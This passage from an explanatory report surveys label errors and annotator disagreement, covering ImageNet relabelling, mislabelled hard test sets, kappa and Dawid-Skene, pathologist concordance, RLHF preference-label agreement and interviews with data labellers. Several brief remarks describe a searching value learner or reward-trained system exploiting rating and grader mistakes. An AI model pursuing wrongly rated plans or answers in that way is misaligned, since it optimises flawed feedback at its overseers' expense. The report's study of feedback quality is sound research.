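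The share of images with several valid labels varies even more, from 14.9% in ReaL to 21.6% in Tsipras and colleagues' sample and 33.3% in the latest count. It depends partly on how many possible labels people consider. In *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, Anzaku, Hong and colleagues (2024) relabelled ImageNetV2, a set of 10,000 newer images collected by nearly the same procedure as the original. They showed labellers 20 suggestions per image, compared with eight in ReaL, and found at least two labels on 47.9% of the images. An earlier study, which they cite, had estimated 34.4% from a sample of the same set.

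### Rules that changed during the work

Volkov and colleagues kept revising their guidelines during the work as they answered new questions in the group chat. They had expected to write the guidelines first and then apply them. They already had a list of ImageNet's known problems, and they assumed that trained people who could talk to one another would handle the rest.

At first the labellers had to mark every object they could find. In a photograph of a balloon, this meant zooming in on a minivan a few dozen pixels wide, which they could recognise only from its surroundings. The set of labels depended on how hard each person looked, so the researchers changed the instruction to cover only objects that stand out at first glance.

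Labellers also asked whether a toy gun is a gun, and whether a face in a mirror counts as a face. The researchers added marks to the labels so that users of the data can include or exclude these cases. A toy, drawing or sculpture gets the label of the thing it imitates and the mark "rendition", and an object reflected in a mirror or in water gets the mark "reflection". Because the marks were introduced after labelling began, the labellers had to go back over finished images to add them.

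In some categories, many images did not match the name or definition. "Tiger cat" contained striped domestic cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. WordNet defines "ear, spike, capitulum" as the flowering part of a cereal plant, but nearly all of the category's photographs show maize. The researchers usually changed the name or definition to fit the pictures so that they could keep as many images as possible. This made many labels correct that were wrong under the original definition, so the error rate for such a category depends on whether the auditor corrects the labels or the definition.

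For a few pictures, no rule would settle which label is correct. Two photographs show a white substance on someone's skin. The crowd behind one person suggests a festival and therefore body paint, and the beach behind the other suggests sunscreen, but the substance in each photograph could be body paint or sunscreen.

### People and models labelling together

Volkov and colleagues compared their labellers with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images. When the labellers reviewed a set of difficult pictures on which they and the model had disagreed, they adopted the model's answer or added it to their own about half the time, and otherwise kept their original answer. Relying on either the labellers or the model alone would have added errors, so in a second pass, still under way, the labellers see a model's suggestions next to the written definition of each category.

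Volkov and colleagues conclude that a language model labels better than untrained crowd workers, and that trained people working with a model do better than either alone. The case study only partly supports the second claim, because the people who judged the disputes were also one side of them. The researchers acknowledge that a model's suggestions may nudge a labeller towards its answer. If several models share a mistake, labelling with suggestions could put that mistake into the labels, and the next audit could not rely on similar models to find it.

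The new labels raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 72.5% to 77.6% on images with at least one valid label. The accuracy of EVA-02, a model trained on ImageNet's own labels, rose only from 91.33% to 91.38%. Accepting several labels per image can only raise a score, so removing wrong labels must have lowered EVA-02's score about as much as adding labels raised it. That fits the suspicion that models learn the labelling mistakes in their training data. But Volkov and colleagues relabelled only the validation set and make no claim about how many of the million or so training labels are wrong.

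### Why hard examples are often mislabelled ones

When recognition models score close to 100% on a test, researchers often build a harder one from the examples that models still get wrong. This also collects mislabelled examples, because a correct answer counts as an error when the label is wrong.

If 500 of 10,000 test images (5%) are mislabelled, a model that is right on 95% of the correctly labelled images makes 475 real mistakes. If it also names the true object in the 500 mislabelled images, the scoring counts those answers as failures too, so wrong labels cause 500 of its 975 failures, or 51%. For a model that is right on 99% of the correctly labelled images, real mistakes drop to 95 and the share caused by wrong labels rises to 84%. The share falls if the model has learned to repeat some of the wrong labels. If the first model repeats half of them, wrong labels cause 250 of its 725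 failures, or 34%.

Guo measured the effect on ImageNet's validation set, using Volkov and colleagues' labels as the truth. One network, ResNet-50, misclassifies a quarter of the images, and 28% of those have a wrong original label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. All 66 networks in the main comparison misclassify the same 1,892 images. The new labels are conclusive for 1,833 of these, of which 61% have a wrong original label and another 26% have a correct one but show several objects. In 71% of the 1,833, at least one network named something that is in the picture. Only 11% are correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no network recognises, which is the kind of image someone building a hard test would want.

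The consequences are visible in ImageNet-Hard, a published test made of images from ImageNet and similar collections. CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, could not classify any of these images, even after trying 324 different crops of each. The test's makers removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were still wrong. About half of the test's 10,980 images come from ImageNet, and Guo matched most of these to Volkov and colleagues' relabelling. For 32% of the 5,464 matched images with a clear verdict, none of the answers the test accepts was correct.

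Correcting the labels raised the best model's accuracy only from 64.3% to 65.3% on the images that do contain an ImageNet category. The model gained credit for 26% of its former errors but lost credit for 13% of its former successes, in which it had matched the original label although the labelled object was not in the picture. These changes nearly cancelled, so accuracy can barely change even when many of the original labels were wrong.

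A test set built from images that models misclassify can still have mostly correct labels. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that ResNet-50 networks got wrong, from which people then chose clear pictures of single objects. One person labelled a sample of 200 without seeing the models' answers. Of the labels this person could judge, 10% were wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. But the labeller could not judge about 60 of the images, so the true share of wrong labels in the sample could be anywhere from 7% to 37%, and the sample is small.

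Guo's work is a single-author preprint whose code and data are not yet public, and the 61% depends on a relabelling that models helped to produce. The figure is 69% when ReaL's labels are treated as correct, so the main result doesn't depend on which relabelling is used. Not all the difficult images are mislabelled. Guo took the images that at least 50 of the 66 networks get wrong and kept only the 444 that, according to both relabellings, show the labelled category and nothing else. Newer models scored 22% before this filtering and 44% after it, which is still low for images with clean labels.

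A value learner that searches for the highest-rated plan collects mistakes in its ratings in much the same way.

### Answer keys that reject good answers

A grader that compares answers with a key has the same weakness as ImageNet's single label. For example, in VQA v2, a test of questions about pictures, ten people answered each question, and the most common answer became the official one. Guo sampled 50,000 of the questions and calls 19% of the official answers disputed, because fewer than half of the ten people gave them.

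A program that must match the official answer can fail by giving an answer that four of the ten people gave, so the questions that models fail are disputed more often than others. Typically, 44% of the questions that a given model failed were disputed, compared with 66% of those that all six models failed. VQA v2's own, more generous scoring gives full credit for any answer that at least three people gave. Under that rule, 77% of the questions that all six models failed were disputed, presumably because few undisputed questions still count as failures once near misses get credit.

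An answer key can reject a good answer or accept a bad one, and adding more accepted answers fixes only the first kind of mistake. People who investigate only a model's failures will never find the bad answers that the key accepts. Guo found both kinds of mistake when he corrected ImageNet-Hard. Adding newly found categories to the accepted answers, while keeping the old ones, raised the best model's accuracy by 8 percentage points. Removing the wrong old answers as well erased nearly all of that gain. An auditor therefore has to check a sample of the answers that a grader marked right. This matters more when developers train on the grader's verdicts, because the program then learns to give the wrongly accepted answers.

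Auditors increasingly use language models to check labels. Guo used two, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and counted a label as wrong only if both rejected it. On difficult ImageNet pictures whose correct labels people had already established, 86% of the labels the models rejected were wrong, and they caught 68% of all the wrong labels. On ImageNet-A, they caught one of the 14 errors that the human labeller had found. A developer who trusted the models on ImageNet-A because of their results on the first set would have concluded that it had almost no label errors.

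### Which mistakes matter

An error rate counts all mistakes equally, though some do far more harm than others. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) uses wildlife records from Kenya that help determine conservation payments. Companies buy biodiversity credits, and landowners receive money for measured improvements in their ecosystems. If a labeller or program mistakes cattle for a lion, the site appears to have a rare species and may earn more. Confusing two common antelopes would make little difference.

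Lin and colleagues compared the submitted labels with experts' corrections. They measured diversity with a score that can be read as a number of equally common species. The submitted labels gave 8.16 and the corrected ones 4.94, so the mistakes inflated the score by 65%. Random errors may not cancel out in such a score, because any animal mistaken for a rare one adds to the apparent variety.

Experts cannot check every record, and with a purely random sample they would spend much of their time on labels that hardly affect the result. Lin and colleagues group the records by submitted label and camera, and predict how an expert would correct each group. They then sample more heavily from groups that are large and whose corrections could change the score. They weight each checked record by the inverse of its chance of selection, so the estimate is right on average even if the predictions are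 poor. To estimate the plain error rate to within 2 percentage points, their method typically needed 603 expert reviews out of 33,403 records. Random sampling needed 4,154 under a standard guarantee.

The method requires a formula that turns corrected labels into a payment. A developer checking labelled outcomes would have to know which ratings most affect the plans her system will choose.

### When there is no agreed answer to check against

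The wildlife expert can say which animal is in the picture, and the biologist in Utah knew which snake he had photographed. An auditor of preference labels has no such person to ask, so he must decide what would make a label wrong. A labeller may have clicked on the wrong reply, and asking her again would probably reveal the mistake. She may have ignored the instructions, for example by choosing a false reply when accuracy was supposed to come first, and someone could check the facts. Or she may simply want something different from other people, which a comparison with her colleagues' labels could show. A label can pass some of these tests and fail another. If a labeller prefers a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, she may choose it again the next day and most of her colleagues may agree with her, even though the instructions put accuracy first.

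Northcutt and colleagues' rule, that a label is wrong if fewer than three of five reviewers support it, would count many honest preference labels as errors. Suppose 73% of people prefer reply A to reply B, and every labeller and reviewer answers honestly. The rule would reject 87% of the labels for B, because most panels of five would favour A. It would also reject 13% of the labels for A, because some panels would happen to have a majority who prefer B. Overall, the audit would count about a third of the labels as wrong.

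Confident learning would single out the minority more efficiently. A reward model trained on everyone's choices predicts what most people choose, so the labels most likely to be flagged are those that contradict a large majority. Some of these are mistakes, but others may come from people in unusual circumstances, such as the students who need to hear about the Pell Grant. Deleting all the flagged labels would make the dataset more consistent, but it would also remove the evidence that those students exist.

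Auditors with more authority than the labelers still disagree with each other. In OpenAI's early work on summaries, a researcher auditing the contractors would have marked 54% of their choices wrong, but would also have marked about 40% of a fellow researcher's choices wrong. An audit of preferences needs to report how often the auditors disagree with each other, so that readers can tell how much of the reported error is ordinary disagreement.

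Some questions that Volkov and colleagues settled by convention are also much harder for values. They could label a toy gun as a gun with a mark attached, which would do no harm as long as everyone knew the rule. Soares's mechanical figures that imitate happy people raise the same question about imitations, but there the rule determines what the system will try to produce. Marking the figures as renditions would distinguish them from happy people in the data, but someone would still have to decide what a rendition of happiness is worth.

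An auditor may also have no better evidence than the original labeller. Suppose the operator gives a good rating to the plan that abandons the friend in hiding. If the auditor shows the same reassuring report to five more people, they will probably confirm the rating, and the auditor would have to find the friend to discover the mistake.

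## Repeated labelling: how far labellers agree

In repeated labelling, two or more people label the same items without seeing one another's answers. Developers usually do this for a sample of their data, to check the labellers or the instructions, and sometimes for all of it, to combine the answers. Agreement doesn't show that the labels are right, but an auditor can use the method without an expert, an answer key or any better evidence than the original labeller had, which is why most of what researchers know about the quality of preference labels comes from it.

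### Correcting for chance

Suppose two people label chatbot replies "safe" or "unsafe" and agree on 90% of them. If each calls 90% of the replies "safe", they would often agree even by labelling at random. Both would answer "safe" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the replies and "unsafe" on another 1%, which makes 82%. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, measures how much of the remaining gap the labellers close:

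kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here the chance-corrected agreement is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement at the level of chance gives 0.

*PairPref* (2026), a test of whether chatbots set aside a user's remembered preferences when the situation calls for it, contains an extreme case of high agreement that is no better than chance. Two people checked whether the requests in 400 invented situations were natural and answerable. One rejected three situations and the other rejected six, with none in common, so they agreed on 97.75%. Chance would produce 97.77% agreement, so kappa was −0.01. When the same two people judged which replies were acceptable, they agreed only 87.72% of the time, but kappa was 0.73 because they used both answers often.

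A high percentage can therefore hide complete disagreement about the rare cases, which are often the ones a safety check is meant to catch. Kappa has the opposite weakness, because it depends on a handful of answers when rejections are this rare. If the three situations had been among the six, kappa would have been 0.66.

Kappa also helps to compare tasks with different numbers of possible answers. The researchers in Ziegler and colleagues' project agreed with each other on about 60% of four-way choices, a kappa of about 0.47. Two people who agree on 73% of two-way choices have almost the same kappa. The hired labellers matched the researchers on only 38% of the four-way choices about sentiment, a kappa of 0.17.

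### What voting adds

If three labellers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. All three are right in 51.2% of cases (0.8³), and exactly two are right in 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). With five such labellers, the majority is right 94.2% of the time.

If a tenth of the items mislead everyone, as the smooth snakes did, and labellers are right 80% of the time on the rest, a majority vote of three labellers is right on 80.6% of all items. With eleven labellers it is right on about 89%, and adding more can't raise this above 90%. Checking for disagreement won't reveal the misleading items, because everyone gives them the same wrong label.

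A simple vote also gives a careless labeller as much weight as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each labeller's error rates and the right answers together, starting with neither. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal label 100 photographs, half of which show cats. All three agree on 47. Ann disagrees with the other two on 11, Ben on 21 and Cal on 21. To keep the sums short, assume that each of them is equally accurate on cats and on other pictures. One round then goes as follows:

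1. Treat the majority's answer as the truth for each photograph.
2. Count how often each labeller matches it. Ann matches on 89 photographs, and Ben and Cal on 79 each.
3. Use these rates to recalculate how likely each photograph is to show a cat.

Suppose Ann labels a photograph "cat" and Ben and Cal label it "no cat". Ann's answer multiplies the odds of a cat by 0.89/0.11, or about 8.1. Ben's and Cal's answers each multiply them by 0.21/0.79, or about 0.27. If the odds start even, they end at about 0.57 to 1, a 36% chance of a cat.

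The next round uses these probabilities in place of the majority's answers, so Ann gets some credit for the photographs on which she disagreed with everyone else. Repeating the round until the numbers stop changing gives an accuracy of 95% for Ann and 70% for each of the others. Ann's label now outweighs those of the two people who disagreed with her, and the photograph has a 78% chance of showing a cat. The full method keeps separate error rates for each category, so it can also handle a labeller who misses many cats but never labels something else as a cat.

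The method identifies Ann as the best labeller because Ben and Cal each agree with her on 68 photographs but with each other on only 58. This works if the three make their mistakes independently. If Ben and Cal had learned from the same faulty guidebook, they would agree with each other most, and the method would give Ann a lower rating because of labels she got right.

### Pathologists and breast biopsies

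Expert labellers still disagree. For *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) chose one slide from each of 240 biopsies. Three internationally recognised experts diagnosed every slide separately, then settled on a reference diagnosis for each in four day-long meetings. After that, 115 pathologists from eight American states each diagnosed 60 of the slides as they would in their own practice, producing 6,900 diagnoses in total.

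The four categories included atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it) and ductal carcinoma in situ, or DCIS (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts).

| Reference diagnosis | Pathologists matched it | Pathologists chose something more serious | Pathologists chose something less serious | Experts' own first readings matched it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, no atypia | 87% | 13% | – | 91% |
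| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% | 80% |
| DCIS | 84% | 3% | 13% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | – | 4% | 97% |

Overall, 75.3% of the diagnoses matched, which gives a kappa of about 0.66. Before they met, the three experts had all given the same diagnosis on 75% of the slides. Elmore and colleagues explain that the appearance of tissue varies continuously from benign to malignant and that the categories impose boundaries on it. Invasive cancer is at one end, where most people agree, while atypia has a boundary on either side.

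The pathologists had some idea of when they might be wrong. They matched the reference on 81% of the readings they rated easier and 62% of those they rated harder. Asking labellers how difficult they found an item may therefore be a cheap substitute for paying more people to label it.

The 48% measures agreement with the diagnoses that three respected colleagues reached after a discussion, which is not quite the same as accuracy. Elmore and colleagues point out that nobody has shown the panel's diagnoses to predict patients' outcomes any better than the participants' did. The test also differed from normal practice, where atypia makes up 4% to 10% of biopsies rather than 30%, and where pathologists usually look at several slides and can order further tests.

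Pathologists also disagree with their own earlier diagnoses. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites earlier work in which pathologists reread material they had diagnosed months before. They repeated their own diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of DCIS and 53% of atypia. These figures are close to the rates at which Elmore and colleagues' participants matched the panel. If pathologists held different but fixed standards, they would agree with themselves much more than with others. Much of the disagreement about atypia therefore seems to arise because the same pathologist reads the same material differently on different occasions.

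Even evidence gathered later about the patient may not show which label was correct. For *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, 13 specialists from the United Kingdom and Ireland reviewed digital slides of ten biopsies on which a local group had failed to agree. In all ten cases, doctors had later removed more tissue with a vacuum-assisted needle and found no remaining atypia, and the patient's next annual mammogram was normal. These results don't show whether the first sample contained atypia, because the first biopsy may have removed it all.

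Panels like these supply training labels. *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures for Automated Differentiation* used 240 digital slides for which three experts had agreed on a diagnosis at meetings. A consensus diagnosis gives a program one category per slide, but doesn't show whether the experts agreed immediately or only after long discussion.

### Agreement on preference labels

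OpenAI chose and supervised its labellers carefully for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), its follow-up to the work of Ziegler and colleagues. It paid them to train on a shared set of examples, kept those who were fast enough and agreed often enough with the researchers, answered questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest. When the labellers then picked the better of two summaries, they agreed with one another on 72% of comparisons in the training data. On one subset, they agreed with the researchers, who had written the instructions, 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

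These rates depended heavily on which summaries the labellers compared. Researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest pairs, where both summaries came from the same trained model, and about 80% of the easiest, where a person had written one of the summaries.

For InstructGPT, labellers compared replies to requests of all kinds. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the contractors who produced the training data, whom OpenAI had selected with a screening test, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, which had not taken a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Anthropic did not filter its labellers by agreement. It chose them for how well they wrote and how interesting their conversations with the model were, on the theory that such people would have better judgement. *Training a Helpful and Harmless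 Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports "poor" agreement between researchers and these labellers, about 63%, where guessing gives 50%.

An agreement rate of 73% can arise in very different ways. Every comparison might divide people 84 to 16, in which case two people would agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16², or about 0.73. Or people might be unanimous on 46% of comparisons and evenly split on the other 54%. In the first case, taking the majority of three labels would raise agreement with a further person from 73% to 79%. In the second, it would make no difference, because a vote cannot help where opinion is evenly split. When OpenAI took the majority of three labels on the summaries for which it had enough, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%, which is much closer to the first case.

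The limit on a reward model's accuracy also depends on how disagreement is distributed. In the InstructGPT project, a perfect model could predict 84% of labellers' choices if disagreement were equally likely on every comparison, but only 73% if labellers split 50–50 on some comparisons and agreed on the rest. The actual reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labellers whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% of the choices of other labellers. A developer needs several labels per comparison to find out which pattern applies. OpenAI usually collected one, to save money in the InstructGPT project and to cover more comparisons in the summary project.

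That may have been a sensible choice for training. In the summary project, leaving out labellers with poorer agreement did not improve the reward model, and low-confidence labels were still better than none. This is roughly what the theory of random errors would predict.

This arithmetic does not show whether the 16% are mistaken or want something different, because the vote of three predicts the next person's choice equally well in both cases.

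### Figures from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies report agreement rates in much the same range, but their tasks differ too much to show a trend. In *TaP* (2025), which presents a method for generating preference data automatically, people agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs of replies. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models on long research reports, agreement was 63% at first and rose to about 85% after the labellers discussed their answers.

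OpenAI's researchers saw a similar effect in 2020, when their agreement reached about 95% on summaries they had discussed. Discussion can raise agreement because one labeller points out an error the other missed, which is a good reason to change an answer, or because one labeller gives way to a more confident colleague. The higher figure doesn't show which happened, and answers given after a discussion no longer count as independent votes.

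Some reports make ordinary agreement sound better than it is. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, three people chose among four possible answers for each item. All three agreed on 39.18% of items, two agreed on 52.54%, and all three chose different answers on 8.29%. The paper calls this "a high level of annotation consistency", because guessing would produce full agreement on only 6.25%. But on average, two labellers agreed on about 57% of items, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.42 if they used the four answers equally often, and a lower one if they favoured some answers over others.

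Language models agree with one another more than people do. In *TaP*, pairs of models gave the same preference label over 90% of the time. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) asked 468 people recruited online to rate 900 chatbot replies, with about five people rating each reply. On a scale that corrects for chance, as kappa does, each person's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32, while OpenAI's model o3 scored 0.58 against the human average. The researchers count this in favour of using the model, and they tended to side with it when they reviewed disagreements themselves. However, a model could score well on this comparison either by avoiding careless slips or by sharing the crowd's mistakes. High agreement among models is even weaker evidence that their labels are right, since models trained on similar text may make similar errors.

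Labellers agree more when they judge one quality at a time. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), people judged helpfulness and safety separately, and agreed on 69.00% of comparisons for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. When they had to combine both in one choice, agreement fell to 61.65%. Two labellers may see the same faults in two replies and still disagree over whether a helpful but risky reply is better than a safe but useless one. *Athena* (2024) had three people judge the behaviour of an AI agent, and found a kappa of 0.76 for safety but 0.44 for helpfulness. It attributes the lower agreement on helpfulness to the lack of a shared definition of "helpful".

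### The same labeller, asked twice

Asking the same person the same question again separates some careless answers from settled differences of taste. Researchers seldom do this for preference labels. One exception is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how people want chatbots to use what they remember about a user. Ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same reply in 68.0% of them. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one reply "much better" and 58.6% where they had first called it "slightly better".

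Leaving ties aside, a person who has a settled preference but reports it correctly only 80% of the time would agree with themselves 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Two such people with identical preferences would also agree 68% of the time, which is within the range that studies report for different people. So the usual agreement rates do not by themselves prove that labellers want different things.

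This is a small study of one kind of question, and with 75 comparisons the true rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. People may also have changed their minds for good reasons. Still, the result undermines the assumption that a labeller who gives a minority answer holds a minority view. A developer would have to ask her more than once to find out whether she does.

### Does background explain the disagreement?

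Labels can depend on whom a company hires to produce them. OpenAI's InstructGPT labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* warns that their identity, beliefs and culture may have affected their judgements.

Two datasets let researchers study how far different groups of people agree when they rate chatbot conversations. For DICES (2023), Lora Aroyo and colleagues at Google had a large and varied group of people rate the safety of the same conversations. One part contains more than 100 ratings for each of 350 conversations, along with each rater's age group, gender and ethnicity. For PRISM (2024), by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, 1,500 people from 75 countries held their own conversations with language models and rated the replies. DICES is better for isolating differences in judgement,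 because everyone saw the same material. In PRISM, people chose what to talk about, so two groups may give different ratings partly because they asked about different things. But PRISM covers subjects that the designers of a fixed set of conversations might never have included.

A difference between groups can be real and still explain little of the disagreement between individuals. Suppose 70% of one group and 60% of another call a reply unsafe. Two people from the first group agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and two people from different groups agree 54% of the time. Knowing a labeller's group hardly helps to predict her answer. But the difference can still decide the label if a company hires all its labellers from one group, especially when opinion on a reply is almost evenly split.

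Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, treat characteristics such as age and ethnicity as proxies for cultural values, just as the cost of care was a proxy for illness. They also group labels more directly, by the reasons labellers gave for them.

### A dataset of agreed moral judgements

Some developers deal with disagreement by leaving out the questions that cause it. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples for testing whether language models can predict common moral judgements. Workers on Mechanical Turk wrote most of the scenarios, such as one in which somebody gets too much change and knowingly leaves with it. Other workers then labelled them again. For three of the five tasks, the researchers kept an example only if at least four out of five people agreed. Longer stories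 came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the writer was in the wrong, and the researchers kept only those with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement.

The researchers avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment because they wanted to test whether models had learned the basics, and such a test needs answers that few people would dispute. They put about 1,000 Reddit stories on which voters were split between 40% and 60% into a separate set without labels. A story on which 80% of voters agreed belongs in neither this set nor the labelled one, although many everyday disagreements are probably like that.

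Five people is also a small sample. If a question divided the population evenly, at least four of the five would still agree 37.5% of the time by chance. Few such questions should have reached that stage, because the writers had instructions to make their cases clear, but many of those that did would have passed the filter.

Hendrycks and colleagues checked one cultural difference by asking workers in India to relabel the short test examples on everyday morality. The majority of ten Indian workers matched the original label on 93.9% of them. The researchers suspect that unfamiliar idioms caused many of the mismatches. This result is reassuring about the examples in the collection, but it is weaker evidence of moral agreement between the countries, because the collection already excluded examples on which the original labellers disagreed.

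One part of ETHICS comes close to the labelled outcomes that Soares had in mind. Workers ranked short scenarios by how pleasant they would be for the person involved, and the researchers trained a model to give each scenario a score. The model learned to separate many pleasant scenarios from unpleasant ones. But it scored winning $100,000 above winning $101,000, and the death of everyone on Earth above a severe car accident. The model was small by current standards, and a newer one would probably avoid these mistakes. Still, they show that high agreement on ordinary cases does not prevent mistakes on unusual ones, which a system searching for the best outcome would reach.

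### Error to remove, or information to keep?

Most of the methods described so far treat disagreement as error. Developers take a vote, estimate each labeller's reliability, make labellers discuss their answers, or delete the items on which they differ. The retest figures support this view, since people who contradict themselves within three days must have been wrong at least once, unless they changed their minds. There is also a practical argument for it, because a chatbot has to send one reply even if many people would have preferred another.

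Aroyo and Chris Welty criticised this approach in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015). They called it a myth that every item has one correct label, and argued that disagreement may come from the labeller, from an ambiguous item or from categories that don't fit. More detailed instructions can force people to agree without making the item any less ambiguous. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022), Barbara Plank proposed the term "human label variation" to distinguish cases where several answers are plausible from mistakes. All three researchers wanted developers to keep and publish every labeller's answer instead of only the winning one.

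Removing examples that labellers disagree on can also remove the most useful ones. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that if developers select summary comparisons for high agreement, the remaining comparisons may teach a reward model only superficial features. Labellers can easily choose a fluent summary over a garbled one, but they disagree more when both are fluent and one leaves out something that may or may not matter, and the reward model needs examples of these cases too.

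Dawid and Skene's method has a similar problem when applied to preferences. It assumes that each item has a true answer, so if a labeller often disagrees with the others, it assigns her a high error rate and gives her votes less weight. That is right for a careless labeller, but the method would do the same to the only labeller who had ever needed a Pell Grant. The InstructGPT researchers suggested instead giving more weight to labellers from a minority group when the text mainly affects that group.

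The simplest way to keep disagreement in the training data is to train on proportions. If seven of ten people call a reply unsafe, the program's target is 0.7 instead of "unsafe". This works well for a recogniser, which can report the probability and leave the decision to whoever uses it. But the proportion still mixes slips with differences in interpretation and values, and it is unreliable when there are few labels. If a question divides people 60 to 40, five randomly chosen labellers will all give the same answer about 9% of the time.

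Keeping contradictory labels can also damage a reward model. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, training on pairs that reflected opposite preferences led the models to learn spurious cues such as text formatting. The researchers doubt that a single reward model can represent such varied preferences, which fits the finding that pooled comparisons produce a Borda count. They got better results when they first wrote down the reason for each preference. With the reasons recorded, two labels need not contradict each other when one person prefers the shorter reply and another prefers the longer one.

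Other researchers model the labellers as well as the items. Parappan and Henao review several such methods and find a weakness in each. Some learn a separate adjustment for every labeller, which helps little with new labellers. Others predict answers from labellers' backgrounds, but one of these needs many labels per item from a varied group, which is expensive. Parappan and Henao's own method sorts the labels into groups that reflect similar values, for example by clustering the reasons labellers wrote. It then trains one program with an adjustment for each group, and penalises the program if its average prediction for a group differs from that group's labels. They report better predictions than earlier methods on several datasets.

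In tests of the version that clusters reasons, the program uses the labeller's written explanation to determine which group to use. A new user of a chatbot has not labelled or explained anything, so somebody still has to decide whose values should shape the reply.

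## Interviews and workplace studies: how labelling is done

When two labels disagree, the labels alone don't show whether a labeller was in a hurry, lacked training or had instructions that made no sense for the item. To find out, researchers have interviewed the people who order and produce labels, and watched some of them at work.

### Problems that surface late

For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people who built AI systems for uses where mistakes can do serious harm. Twenty-three worked in or on projects in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in Africa, mostly Nigeria. Nineteen worked on health, ten on food and farming, and others on loans, landslides or poaching.

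The researchers looked for "data cascades", in which a fault in the data causes further trouble later. Ninety-two percent of the interviewees described at least one, and 45.3% described two or more. Some cascades took two or three years to show up.

| Source of the trouble | Share of interviewees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions in use differed from the training data | 54.7% | Traffic cameras shifted slightly and the program stopped detecting violations |
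| Developers didn't know the subject well enough | 43.4% | A program predicted the wrong poaching sites |
| Developers and data collectors had different incentives | 32.1% | A health worker lost interest in careful records because the pay never changed |
| Nobody recorded how the data had been collected | 20.8% | A robotics team lost four months of medical data after collaborators changed the format |

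Only some of these are labelling faults. The clearest example came from a developer in India who used an insurer's past decisions as labels for whether a claim should succeed. The developer estimated that 10–15% of those decisions were wrong, and nobody could correct them. In the poaching case, the developers learned from patrollers that most attacks were missing from the records.

Interviewees gave several reasons why data work gets little attention. New models lead to publications and jobs, whereas improvements to data are hard to measure and seldom rewarded. Clients and funders were reluctant to pay for good labels. University courses used clean, ready-made datasets, yet 74% of the interviewees had to collect their own. They often relied on nurses, farmers or patrollers, who recorded the data on top of their normal jobs for little or no extra pay. A few interviewees reported that field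 workers had made data up.

The percentages are shares of interviewees who mentioned a problem. Sambasivan and colleagues found many of these interviewees through professional networks and interviewed them about data problems, so the 92% is not the share of AI projects that go wrong. The most frequently mentioned cause may not be the most damaging, and developers may notice a field worker's carelessness more readily than their own.

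### Who decides what a label means

Labellers describe a different difficulty. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) spent several weeks at two labelling companies and carried out 24 interviews there and elsewhere in the industry. The company in Buenos Aires employed about 200 people, mainly from very poor neighbourhoods, and paid them the legal minimum of $1.70 an hour. The company in Sofia paid refugees and migrants from the Middle East for each picture they labelled.

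In one Sofia project, a client wanted faces in photographs labelled to train facial recognition for mobile phones. The client's email told labellers to give each face a sex, an age group and one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or Afroamerican. The list had no separate entry for people from the Middle East, where nearly all the labellers came from. The labeller who ran the project said it was easy and that nobody had asked him any questions about it.

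Labellers at both companies usually took their doubts to a superior instead of discussing them with one another. In Buenos Aires a question could pass from labeller to reviewer, team leader and quality analyst before it reached the client, who had the final say. One reviewer had been sure of her interpretation until a client rejected it, and she concluded that she had been wrong. When another client let the team invent categories for vehicles at a petrol station, the quality analyst tried to guess which ones the client would like. She also said the client would not pay for a second person to check the counts.

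Some of this is well justified. The founder of the Sofia company said that bad labels come less from laziness than from people reading the same instruction differently, and a client knows what the product is for. Labellers told Miceli and colleagues that clear rules and fewer categories made the work easier. But if the categories are wrong, this arrangement gives the people who look at every picture little reason to mention it.

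*The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), based on 55 interviews and 210 sets of instructions, found that platform workers in Venezuela had no way to send comments to the clients whose tasks they did. One of them, Gonzalo, labelled hate speech. He said that a demand to kick Latinos out would not count as hateful under the client's rules, though a Latino would read it differently, and that the client would mark his work as wrong if he followed his own judgement.

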